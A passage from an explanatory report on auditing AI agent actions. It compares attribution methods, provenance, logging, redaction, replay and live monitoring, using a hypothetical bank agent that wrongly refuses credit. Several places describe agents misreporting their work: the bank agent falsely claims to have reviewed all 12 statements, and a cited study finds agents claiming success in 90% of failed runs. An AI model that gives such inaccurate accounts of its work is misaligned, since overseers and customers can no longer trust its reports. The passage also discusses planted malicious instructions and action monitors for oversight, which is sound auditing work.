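- If it deletes the loan's line but leaves the record's total at $1,395, the agent can still compute 45% and refuse.
- If it deletes the whole record, the agent has no debt figures. It may call the bureau again or refuse for lack of information.
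- If it corrects the record only in the context at step 8, the calculator's earlier result of 45% is still there.
- If it deletes the line, corrects the total to $1,085 and runs the agent again from the end of step 5, the calculator should return 35%.

Only the last of these tests measures what the bank wants to know. For a single prediction, the tester can remove a feature and recompute the output, but in an agent's run, later steps copy and transform an input, so the tester also has to remove anything derived from it. The lineage graph helps by listing the items that may contain something derived from the loan.

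### From deletion to context attribution

Testing every sentence separately takes many model calls. ContextCite estimates the effects of many sources from a smaller number of random deletions:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose random subsets of the sources, so that each source is in about half of them.
3. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would give its original response.
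4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability, on a transformed scale, from the sources present.
5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the weights for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It predicted the effects of deletions better than methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

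These were single responses to a fixed context. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted the idea to agents. They reveal a run to the model one item at a time and measure how much each new item Cᵢ raises the probability of the agent's final action:

gain(i) = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Within the items that have the largest gains, they score individual sentences. The score adds the drop from removing the sentence to a second quantity, which they call "hold":

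hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C)

The drop measures whether the sentence was necessary, and the hold measures whether it would have been sufficient. In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent mistakenly issues a refund. No error message appears, but attribution points to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

Qian and colleagues evaluated the method on eight runs they constructed. In 94% of cases, the sentence it ranked first was one that human annotators had chosen, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and deleting one sentence at a time. That gap is equivalent to one of the eight runs. The annotators chose the sentences that seemed most likely to have contributed, so the test measures agreement with human expectations more than it measures causes.

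Another weakness of "hold" is that a sentence can look insufficient alone even when it is decisive in combination with others. In the bank's case, a model given only the line about the loan would not refuse, because it would have neither the policy nor the customer's income.

### One action, several questions

Attribution methods often look for one main cause. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues label a primary component for each action they study, along with a chain of events where one applies. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues object that different questions about the same action have different answers. For example, when an airline's AI agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the booking number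 comes from the customer's first message.

Similarly, in the bank's refusal, the 40% limit comes from the policy, the 45% from the bureau's record, and the false claim about 12 statements perhaps from the list of files. A customer who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may need to know all three sources.

Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 audit questions about recorded runs, each with one correct source step. The questions cover which policy an action followed, where a value came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. Their system uses three small open models to rank the earlier steps by relevance to the question, and another model chooses among the top candidates when the three disagree. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole run, was right 60.4% of the time, though newer models may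 do better. The system can suggest where an auditor should look, but it was wrong more than a third of the time, so a bank should not send its answers to customers unchecked.

In the same test, ContextCite found the right source for 37% to 42% of questions, and leaving out one step at a time did so for 32% to 45%. These figures are weak evidence of how well deletion finds causes. The researchers did not give either method the audit question, and they ran both on the small stand-in models instead of GPT-4.1. The correct answers also identify the step that introduced the relevant information, which may not be the step with the largest effect. In a separate comparison with open models, some stand-ins found the sources better than the model that had taken the action. This result is easier to explain if the task is to recognise relevant text than if it is to find what influenced that particular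 model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they trace the visible history, not causes inside the model.

### Two sources that are each enough

Deletion tests fail when either of two sources would be enough on its own, for example when the bureau's record and the old application form both list the repaid loan.

| Sources in the context | Debt payments as a share of income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
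| Neither | 35% | Approve |
| Bureau's record only | 45% | Refuse |
| Application form only | 45% | Refuse |
| Both | 45% | Refuse |

With both sources present, each appears irrelevant on its own, although deleting both leads to approval.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this result. It adds the sources one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages the changes. Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. If the bureau's record comes first, it changes the outcome by 1 and the form then adds 0. If the form comes first, the numbers are reversed. The average is:

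(1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2 for each source

The other methods give different answers because they cover fewer orders. A deletion test measures only what a source adds when it comes last, which is 0 for both. The gain used by Qian and colleagues follows the order of the run, so the first source would get all the credit. ContextCite's random deletions come closer to the Shapley value. A straight line fitted to the four equally likely rows of the table gives each source a weight of 1/2, but it cannot represent that one source makes the other redundant, and it would predict a refusal score of 1.25 when both are present.

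*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that calculating Shapley values is feasible only for a small number of documents. With 15 sources there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible subsets. *MaxShapley* (2025) makes the calculation manageable by having a language model score how well each source supports each point of an answer and giving a set of sources the score of its highest-scoring member. If the bureau's record scored 1 and the form 0.8, the record would get 0.6 of the credit and the form 0.4. But these scores measure support, so they do not show which source influenced the model.

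Each document's credit also shrinks as more documents repeat the same fact. If ten documents repeated the loan, each would get one tenth, and a reader might dismiss them all as minor. Provenance can help by showing whether documents share an origin. If the application form had copied the loan from the bureau, the bank should delete the two documents together. If the customer had listed the loan on the form independently, they would be separate sources that agree.

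Redundant evidence can distort research as well as individual audits. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark for attribution in long documents. The benchmark's makers had found the source of each answer by masking parts of a page and had filtered out ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions about single pages, the benchmark kept 68% of those whose answer appeared in one place but only 37% of those whose answer also appeared elsewhere. Such a benchmark contains fewer duplicates than real documents do. Bank files, for example, often repeat the same debt in statements, applications and bureau records. Methods tested on the benchmark may therefore score too high.

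### Declaring dependencies while the work runs

Instead of working out afterwards what a model call depended on, designers can limit what it receives. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, call this execution lineage. Designers divide the work into steps that form a graph, and each step may use only the inputs it has declared. The model writes the content of a step, but it does not decide which steps exist or read anything undeclared. The software gives each step an identity:

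k = h(specification, inputs, identities of the steps before it)

The function h turns these items into a short code that changes if any of them changes. If a step's code is unchanged, the software reuses the stored result; otherwise it reruns that step and the ones that depend on it. The lineage here controls what runs, whereas ordinary provenance describes what happened after the fact.

Rosen and Rosen, of the company ThruWire, tested the idea with GPT-5.2 on a memo about expanding telehealth (medical care by phone or video). In the first task, they introduced new information about staff recruitment that had no bearing on the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in all three runs, while two systems without a graph rewrote it every time. One of these added recruitment material in two runs, and the other did so in all three, even though it had received a notice of what had changed.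 In the second task, the researchers added a budget constraint to an intermediate document. All the systems included it in the final memo, but only the graph system kept the memo fully consistent with the documents behind it.

Three runs per task is a very small sample, and the graph system succeeded in the first task largely because it was given a graph in which the recruitment material did not lead to the memo. The other systems' failures are more informative, because they suggest that irrelevant text can affect a model's output simply by being in its context. This is a reason both to restrict the context and not to rule out an input as a cause just because it should not have mattered.

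The bank could define a step called "assess debts" and declare the bureau's record and all 12 statements as its inputs. The software would then supply all 12 statements, so the agent could no longer stop at three. The model might still overlook the repayment in July, but an auditor would have only 13 inputs to test instead of the whole context.

Exact lineage does not guarantee the right inputs, however. If the designers declared only the latest three statements, the graph would still be exact, but the refusal would be just as wrong. If the customer then applied again with the bureau's record and other inputs unchanged, the step would have the same identity, so the software would reuse the wrong debt figure. The approach also makes an agent less flexible, since designers have to know in advance what each step will need. That is realistic for credit decisions, which follow a set procedure,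 but less so for an open-ended investigation.

### Whether responsibility requires provenance

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can properly assign responsibility for harm an agent causes without a record of this kind. Their premise is that harm can arise from a combination of parts that each pass their own checks. They argue that dividing responsibility for such harm requires knowing how much each party contributed and what each could have foreseen, and that ordinary logs are too coarse to show this. They conclude that a responsible system needs provenance that measures contributions, traces them to parties and is available early enough for someone to intervene.

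They define the contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ without p's relevant decisions]

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions that could have prevented the harm, for example through standards or monitoring.

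The bank's case supports the first premise. The bureau's record was correct as of its date, the policy was clear and the calculator worked, but together they produced a mistaken refusal. Someone who checked each part separately could have missed the problem.

The measure of contribution is harder to defend. It applies the deletion test to parties, so it fails in the same way when either of two parties' contributions would be enough to produce the decision. Suppose the bureau supplied the outdated loan and another company supplied the application form that repeated it. The refusal would stand if either contribution alone were removed, so κ is zero for both companies and neither bears any responsibility. Hu and colleagues include a rule that contributors must not escape responsibility because the system is complex, but it covers only parties whose κ is above zero. Shapley values would give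 each company a share, although someone would still have to decide whether equal causal shares mean equal blame.

Their experiments do not estimate κ either. They trained monitors to predict, from the steps so far, whether an agent was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of tasks, so they are useful for deciding when to stop a run. But a prediction of failure corresponds at most to the first term in the formula. To estimate the second, the researchers would have had to remove or change a party's decisions and observe the result. In one example, a monitor gives a risk of 0.51 to runs in which a web agent has typed a misdirected search. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the developer of the search skill for failing to set limits. That may be fair, but it is their own judgement and does not follow from the monitor's output.

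Hu and colleagues claim that provenance is necessary, but they acknowledge that their framework can still identify the responsible parties without full provenance, from a list of who supplied which component. If a bank accepts responsibility in advance for all its agent's refusals, the customer does not need to prove which input caused a mistake. Hu and colleagues regard a record as inadequate if it only allows investigation after the harm has occurred, but a refused customer needs that kind of investigation to appeal.

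When the parties dispute who was at fault, they still need a record that covers all of them. The bank's record can be simple. The date of the bureau's record, the list of 12 statements and which three the agent opened are enough to show that the bureau labelled its data correctly, and that the bank let its agent rely on old data without checking newer files. Assigning each party a numerical share of responsibility would add little.

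## What each form of explanation gains and costs

The bank could explain its refusal with the agent's self-report, a log-based summary, the intermediate steps or the data lineage. The table compares these four explanations, assuming the bank recorded the contents of all tool calls.

| Question | Self-report | Log-based summary | Intermediate steps | Data lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent decide? | It declined, because 45% exceeds 40% | The same | The same, in step 8 | The same, as the end point of the graph |
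| What did it do? | "Reviewed all 12 statements", which is false | Opened three of 12 statements and called the bureau | All eight steps, in order | The calls that fed into the refusal |
| Why did it open only three statements? | No answer | No answer, or a reason taken from the written reasoning | Possibly a stated reason, which may not be the real one | No answer |
| Which source was wrong? | No mention of the bureau's record | The record's age, if the program includes it | The record's date, if the reader notices it | A path from the 45% to the record and its date |
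| What did it never look at? | Nothing, according to the message | Nine statements, if the program looks for gaps | Nine statements, if the reader compares steps 3 and 4 | Nine statements, if someone searches for listed files that no step used |
| Can a reader check the account without trusting the agent? | Only against the log | Yes, if each claim points to the log | Yes for calls and results, no for written reasoning | Yes for what the agent read, but only a deletion test can establish what mattered |

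None of these explanations can reveal the repayment. At best, they give someone a reason to open the July statement. The trace contains the most information, but the reader has to find the flaw in it. A log-based summary can include the flaw, but only if the program that generates the summary checks for flaws of that kind.

### Reading time and tokens

The bank's run has eight steps, but many runs are far longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests that an agent handling a loan application with several documents might make hundreds of calls to other software. In the tests by Vineis and colleagues, a trace plus the instructions for explaining it could exceed 250,000 tokens. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 13 hours to read that much, assuming roughly three quarters of an English word per token. Most readers would skip nearly all of it, but they would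 need to know which parts were safe to skip.

A model can read the trace instead, but the bank pays for those tokens every time. Lineage can narrow what the model has to read. In the telehealth experiment by Rosen and Rosen, the system with a dependency graph used 382 input tokens to handle the irrelevant update, while the systems without a graph used about 11,700. The saving was much smaller when the update affected the memo, at 8,461 tokens against about 11,400. The graph system also took 74 seconds in that case, about twice as long as the others, because it reran the affected steps one after another.

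### Storage

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data agents leave on disk. In a working system that prepares price quotes, one task left 131 MB of data but delivered 2.6 MB of files. That task was unusually large, and the median was 715 KB.

The researchers also ran the same question-answering tasks in eight frameworks (software kits for building agents). They checked whether the stored data were enough to rebuild the conversation the model received at each call. Agents built with the four frameworks below all answered every question correctly.

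| Framework | Data kept per task | Enough to rebuild the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | Yes |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | No |
| SmolAgents | None | No |

A large record is therefore not necessarily a more complete one. Much of the difference comes from frameworks that save the entire history again at every step. If each step adds s bytes, such a framework stores this much after n steps:

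s + 2s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds s bytes and the system saves the full history after every step, eight steps take up 36s bytes, instead of the 8s needed to save each addition once. For 200 steps, the total is 20,100s bytes instead of 200s. In one test, an agent reread a 2 KB file 200 times and LangGraph kept 323 MB.

Yu and colleagues then stored each block of text only once and replaced the copies with references. This made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller without reducing how much of the conversation they could rebuild. However, most of the frameworks keep the agent's standing instructions in program code, not in the saved history, so the bank has to store each version of the instructions separately if it wants to know later what it had told the agent to do.

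### Personal data and trade secrets

A log with full contents copies everything the tools return. The customer's statements might include pharmacy purchases, donations and payments to relatives, which don't matter to a credit limit. A more careful agent would have opened all 12 statements, which would have given the decision better evidence but put a year of this personal data in the log instead of three months.

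*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, all now old, on 1,000 scenarios involving private data. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of their final answers contained private data that the task did not require, compared with 68.8% of their messages to one another. In one healthcare workflow, an agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. The study counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even if the data never reach an outsider. A complete log would keep all those internal messages, so it can be much more sensitive than anything the bank sends to customers.

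Traces can also reveal how a company works. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *RedAct*, gave agents 75 specialised tasks along with private instructions that contained formulas, thresholds and procedures. They then measured how much of the benefit other agents could get from the traces alone. The average score was 68.0 without the instructions, 76.5 with them, and 73.7 with instructions that a program had reconstructed from the traces. The reconstruction therefore recovered about two thirds of the benefit:

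(73.7 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) = 0.67

Another method recovered 45%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the traces to make the formulas and thresholds vague while keeping the final outputs, the order of steps and the evidence of tool use. Agents that learned from the rewritten traces did no better than agents without instructions.

The bank would have to be careful with such a tool, because its 40% limit is also a threshold, and customers could not check a refusal if the limit were hidden. The bank has a better reason to hide the details of its fraud checks, which applicants could use to avoid detection.

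### The model provider's retention terms

If the bank uses an outside company's model, that company may also keep the customer's data. The table summarises the terms in late 2026, from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and from OpenAI's developer documentation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days | Keeps logs for detecting misuse for up to 30 days; its Responses interface also stores responses for at least 30 days by default |
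| Agent sessions stored by the provider | Keeps them until the customer deletes them | Keeps them until the customer deletes them |
| Zero retention | On request, but normally not for Fable 5 to 5.2 or Mythos 5 to 5.2 | For approved customers, but OpenAI can exclude models for particular customers |
| Longer retention | Up to two years for flagged content | If the law requires it or to prevent harm |

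Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models since June 2026 because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system intended to detect such attacks without keeping customers' prompts. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys the customer controls.

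Depending on the model, the bank may therefore be unable to stop the provider from keeping a customer's statements for a month. It also cannot count on the provider to keep them longer. If the customer complains in the third month, the bank will probably need its own log, whatever period the law sets for keeping records.

### The argument for recording everything

Despite these costs, there is a strong argument for keeping a complete record of every run:

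1. The bank can derive a summary from the full record, but it cannot derive the full record from a summary.
2. Recording is cheap.
3. Keeping the record does no harm.
4. The bank should therefore record everything and write explanations when someone asks for them.

No record is complete, but a shorter one leaves out more, and the bank cannot know in advance what people will ask. Its log already lacks the agent's reasons and the contents of the nine unopened statements. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that data sufficient to detect a failure may not be sufficient to locate its origin. If the bank had kept only the 45% and the names of the tools, an outdated loan, a wrong income and a faulty calculation would all fit the record. Deriving a summary from a fuller record can still fail, as it sometimes did when Vineis and colleagues gave traces directly to a model.

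The evidence mostly supports the claim that recording adds little delay and needs little storage. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, found that recording added 23 microseconds to each model or tool call, which is 0.008% of a model call lasting 300 milliseconds. They simulated the model and assumed that duration, but the real overhead would have to be thousands of times higher to matter. Yu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 tasks a day would need 51 GB of storage with a wasteful default and 3.1 GB with a compact record of the same conversations.

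Securing the records, controlling who reads them and deleting them when required costs the bank more than disk space. Storing each block of text only once makes deletion harder, because removing a customer's record may remove only the references to its blocks. The bank must then find and delete the blocks that no other record uses. A bank, which already manages sensitive account data, can afford to keep these records.

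Keeping the record can do harm, because a trace can contain personal data and secrets. Supporters of full recording can reply that the bank should limit the harm by redacting records, storing references or hashes instead of contents, or keeping full records only for consequential actions.

### Redaction

Ordinary redaction can remove the evidence of a fault and still leave a customer identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on 240 artificial runs, 210 with a planted fault. In one run, the system should have returned customer A's 64 records but returned 16 of customer B's. Redaction replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders, so a diagnostic program could no longer detect the mismatch, but an encoded copy of A's e-mail address remained in a notification.

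The researchers compared such redaction with two alternatives. A comparison fact gives only the result of a comparison, such as "none of the records belong to the requested customer". A pseudonym replaces an identity with a code that stays the same throughout one run.

| Version of the trace | Faulty runs with correct output after attempted repair (of 210) | Runs that exposed the requested customer's identifier or e-mail address (of 240) |
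|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 240 |
| Redaction by text pattern | 140 | 163 |
| Removal of sensitive fields | 140 | 226 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

The zeros are a best case, because the researchers designed the pseudonyms for the same identifier formats that their simulated attacker searched for. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still single out the right customer in 97 runs, whichever version of the trace they had. Removing certain counts from the version with comparison facts stopped this attack. A second, independently written diagnostic program produced correct output in all 42 of its faulty test runs with pseudonyms, but in 39 with comparison facts.

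For the bank, useful comparison facts would be "bureau record more than six months old: yes" and "statements opened: 3 of 12". Both show weaknesses in the refusal without naming the customer. But someone has to think of these comparisons beforehand, and they would not reveal that a $310 loan decided the case. The method also needs a trusted program that can read the full trace. The method limits what an engineer or outside contractor sees, but the bank still has to protect the full trace.

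### References, hashes and selective records

The bank already keeps its customers' statements, so the log could refer to the September, October and November statements without copying them. This works only if the originals stay available and unchanged. The credit bureau may update its record at any time, so the bank needs its own copy of what the agent received.

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of its prompts and responses. If the bank kept only a hash of the bureau's record, it could later confirm that another copy was identical, but it could not recover the $310 loan from the hash. If the bureau had since changed its record, the hash would show only that the two versions differed. Hashes do not always protect privacy. Anyone with the hash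 of a whole-number percentage could find the percentage by hashing every possible value, unless the software had added secret data before hashing.

Keeping full records only for consequential actions would save the most space, but the bank often learns which runs are consequential only when they end. It could hold every full record for a short period, then keep those of refusals and shorten the rest. It should also keep a sample of full approval records, because it will need them if a customer claims that it treats similar applicants differently.

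These measures make full recording defensible if the bank limits who can see the records and how long it keeps them. For the refusal, the bank should keep the bureau's response, the agent's instructions, the list of 12 statements and references to the three that the agent opened. It does not need a second copy of the payments listed in the statements.

### Whether replay can replace storage

To avoid the storage problem, the bank might keep only the customer's request and the agent's settings, then run the agent again if someone complains. But *NovaFabric* (2026) warns that models hosted by a provider change over time, so running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. Outputs can vary even if the model stays the same. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this partly to rounding, which can depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. A model running alone on a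 local machine with a fixed seed did reproduce its outputs exactly.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on artificial financial tasks. In one task, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, investigated faulty data and decided whether to repair the record, quarantine it or refer it to a person. Across three runs of each case, the agent made the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. It quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. A rerun that reaches the same decision may therefore be a false account of how the original run reached it.

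The share of cases with a unanimous decision also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. The probability that k independent runs all agree is:

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

If an agent behaves a certain way in 90% of independent runs, the chance that it does so every time is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a few matching reruns are weak evidence that an agent always behaves the same way.

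The bank's data would change as well. By February 2027, the bureau might have removed the repaid loan, and the latest three statements would cover different months. The agent might then approve the request, which would be the right decision but would not explain the refusal in December.

Reliable replay uses stored results. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records every model and tool response and returns the recorded response when the same request recurs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) states that such replay requires a record of every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run. Replay therefore cannot replace storage, except for steps in ordinary code, such as the bank's calculation of 1,395 / 3,100, which it can repeat at any time.

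Replay is still useful for testing changes, because Chawla and Koul's software can return recorded results for some calls while running others live with new code. But if a warning about old bureau records led the agent to request the July statement, the recording would contain no result for that call, and the bank would have to supply the statement from its archive.

### Layered explanations

A layered explanation combines these forms by linking each sentence of a summary to the steps behind it, and each step to its sources. The structured report by Vineis and colleagues is a middle layer of this kind. A layered explanation of the refusal might look like this.

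| Summary | Steps | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debt payments are 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%." | 2, 6 and 7 | The policy, three statements, the bureau's record and the calculation |
| "The debts include a $310 loan from a record dated 2 May 2026." | 5 | The bureau's record |
| "The agent opened three of your 12 statements." | 3 and 4 | The list of files and the three statements |

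The customer can read three sentences instead of the whole trace, and an investigator can follow any of them to the original data. The bank can give each reader access only to the layers they need. A false claim to have reviewed all 12 statements would be easier to catch, because its link would lead to only three files. The bank still has to pay for storage, because a link is useless once the data behind it has been deleted.

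Adding links to a summary does not fix a poor choice of what to include. The summary could instead read, "Your debt payments are 45% of your income. Our limit is 40%. We obtained your debts from a credit bureau." Every sentence is true and would have a valid link, but the summary gives the customer no reason to open the bureau's record and check its date. The links might even make the refusal seem more trustworthy.

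The bank can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what every summary must include, such as the date of each outside record, any failed calls and any files the agent listed but did not open. Fixed rules can take these items from the log, so neither the agent nor the summarising model can leave them out. Such a list covers only the kinds of flaw the bank thought of. In this case, also linking to the nine unopened statements would be enough, because staff who followed the links would find the repayment in July.

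## Whether explanations can be produced in real time

Staff can prevent the mistaken refusal by opening the July statement, but only if something prompts them to look before step 8. Whether an explanation can reach them that early depends on what "real time" means.

| Meaning of "real time" | In the bank's case | Is it achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as it happens | The log contains the bureau's record before step 6 begins | Yes, with very little delay |
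| Available before the next action | A warning about the record's age exists before the refusal goes out | Yes for fixed checks and short summaries; for deletion tests, only if the bank holds the refusal |
| Understood in time to intervene | A member of staff reads the warning, sees why it matters and stops the refusal | Sometimes, but people often miss the problem |

The time available to produce an explanation depends on the agent. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang put a typical step at 20 to 30 seconds for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing.

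### Recording and displaying steps

Writing a log event takes a tiny fraction of that time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median delay of 48 microseconds per event for a log that reveals later tampering. A similar system, *AuditWeave* (2026), takes 22 microseconds per event, and *CascadeLedger* (2026) takes 240 microseconds to record a request with about four events.

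These are prototypes, and a bank's systems would be slower. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), permission checks and log writes took about 0.2 milliseconds per round in memory, but 41 to 69 milliseconds in a real product that also scanned for sensitive data and wrote to a database. Even 69 milliseconds is about 0.3% of a 20-second step.

Recording takes more time when the software has to watch the agent from outside. *ExecWeave* (2026) monitors the processes and network connections that an agent starts on a computer, and this monitoring added substantial time to all three workloads in its tests. It can also miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. A bank that controls its agent's tools can avoid both problems by logging the tool calls directly.

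Software can also display written reasoning while the model produces it, if the provider allows it, but people read more slowly than models write. The bank's model used 212 reasoning tokens before it called the bureau, which would take about 3.5 seconds to write at an assumed 60 tokens a second. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 40 seconds to read them, and the agent might have moved on to another step by then.

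A live display of actions has a similar problem. In a position paper, *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps for users to review, which may make them less inclined to supervise it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which participants had to divide their attention between an agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 of them said they had to infer why it made its choices.

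### Capturing lineage during a run

Flowcept, the software that PROV-AGENT extends, captures lineage while the work runs. Small observers attached to each tool send messages to a queue, and a separate service collects and links them, then writes them to a database. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) tested it with up to 100,000 artificial tasks on as many as 1,680 processor cores. The slowdown was close to zero in most cases and 1.7% in the worst one, where every task lasted only a second. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026), Rosendo, Souza and colleagues describe a 40-day plant experiment in which Flowcept recorded the agents' decisions, the model calls and the supercomputer jobs throughout.

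A record may not be available immediately, even if capturing it slows the work only a little. Flowcept keeps the slowdown low partly by holding messages in memory and writing them in batches, and larger batches take longer to reach the database. A bank would need to set the batch size so that the bureau's record becomes searchable before step 8. The slowdown figures measure how much the capture delays the work, so they do not show whether the record would be searchable in time. Souza and colleagues describe PROV-AGENT's capture as "near real-time" but did not measure its overhead.

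People can also question the lineage during a run. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned plain-language questions into database queries about recent steps. The model typically responded in about two seconds, but some of its answers were wrong. During a live chemistry run on ethanol, a scientist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had. The system answered 81 instead of nine because it added up the atoms in all the molecules and fragments in its records. At a bank, a similar error could count a loan twice if two sources list it.

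### Summarising a run in progress

A second model takes seconds to read and assess a step. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, a call to a model judge took 1.2 seconds on average. The system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on local hardware. Both systems judge actions instead of summarising them, so a summary of several sentences might take longer, but it would still often fit within a 20-second step.

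The bank can call a model for only some steps. *Agent-Sentry* first applies fixed rules and a small statistical classifier to the lineage graph, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per run, and calls the model judge for only 3.1% of decisions. This reduces the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run. The bank could similarly use a rule to check for outside records more than six months old, and request a summary only when it finds one.

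The designer of a live summariser also has to choose how much of the trace it rereads after each step. If all eight steps are equally long, rereading the whole trace each time takes 4.5 times as many tokens as reading each step once, the same ratio as for saving the full history at every step. But a summariser that reads only the new step relies on its own earlier summaries for the previous steps. If it writes "statements reviewed" after step 4, later summaries may never mention the nine unopened files.

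The summariser should not wait for the agent to report trouble. *CURA* (2026), which describes a system that raises alarms while an agent operates a computer, reports that agents claimed success in 90% of failed runs and declared failure in none. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a more suitable test for live monitors, which is whether they can find important choices that the agent did not show the user, such as the choice to open three of 12 statements, and point to the evidence.

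The log-based method of Vineis and colleagues has a built-in delay because it uses the agent's next relevant action to work out what the agent takes for granted. After step 5, the trace contains the bureau's debt figure, but nothing yet shows that the agent accepts it. Step 6 concerns income, so the first clear sign is the calculator call at step 7. The method therefore cannot finish explaining step 5 until the agent has chosen that call.

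However, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate events, so the bank's software could hold a call the model has proposed until the explanation of the earlier step is complete. Vineis and colleagues designed their method for finished runs, so a live version would need testing.

### Testing causes before the refusal goes out

Deletion tests are the slowest form of explanation because they require the agent to run again. Suppose the bank wants to test 14 inputs and each replay takes 40 seconds. One after another, the replays take:

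14 × 40 = 560 seconds

Running the 14 replays one after another, each with a different input deleted, takes 9 minutes 20 seconds. If the bank has enough capacity to run all 14 at once, it gets the results after about 40 seconds but still pays for 560 seconds of computing. Running each deletion five times, to allow for random variation, takes 2,800 seconds of computing. Testing every pair of inputs, in case two sources repeat the same debt, adds 91 replays, or 3,640 seconds if each pair is tested once.

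The tests can't start until the agent has reached a decision. At step 5 the bank does not yet know that the agent will refuse, so it cannot measure what the loan contributed to the refusal. At step 8 it can hold the proposed message, run the tests in parallel and release or stop the message a minute later. A customer who has asked for a higher limit would hardly notice this delay, but a shopper waiting for a fraud check on a card payment would notice it.

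For this refusal, ordinary code could give a useful answer almost instantly. It would subtract each debt in turn from the monthly total of $1,395 and compare the remainder with the policy limit of $1,240. Removing any debt of $155 a month or more would change the result, so the code would flag the $310 loan. This tests the bank's rule and not the model, but staff could use it to see which debts are worth verifying before the refusal goes out.

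### Before, during and after an action

An explanation given before an action can include what the agent intends to do and the evidence so far. Before step 8, a reader could learn that the agent is about to decline, that payments are 45% of income and that nine statements remain unopened. The explanation can't include the outcome, because the message may fail to send or the agent may do something else, as happened with the coding agents that abandoned many of their planned steps. An explanation given during the action can cover only progress. One given afterwards can cover the result, but by then it is too late to prevent that result.

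Jang and Sundar argue that users benefit most from an explanation of the planned steps before the agent starts, when they can still correct its assumptions. They suggest explaining uncertainty during or after the work, since an agent may not know beforehand what it will fail to find. They also note that ChatGPT's agent mode lets users pause the agent or take over the browser, but not give the agent a new instruction during the task. A warning about the bureau's record would be much more useful if staff could respond by telling the agent to open the other nine statements.

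Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents at all these stages by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. At the bank, setting limits might mean requiring all 12 statements before any refusal, which would have prevented this mistake without anyone watching the run.

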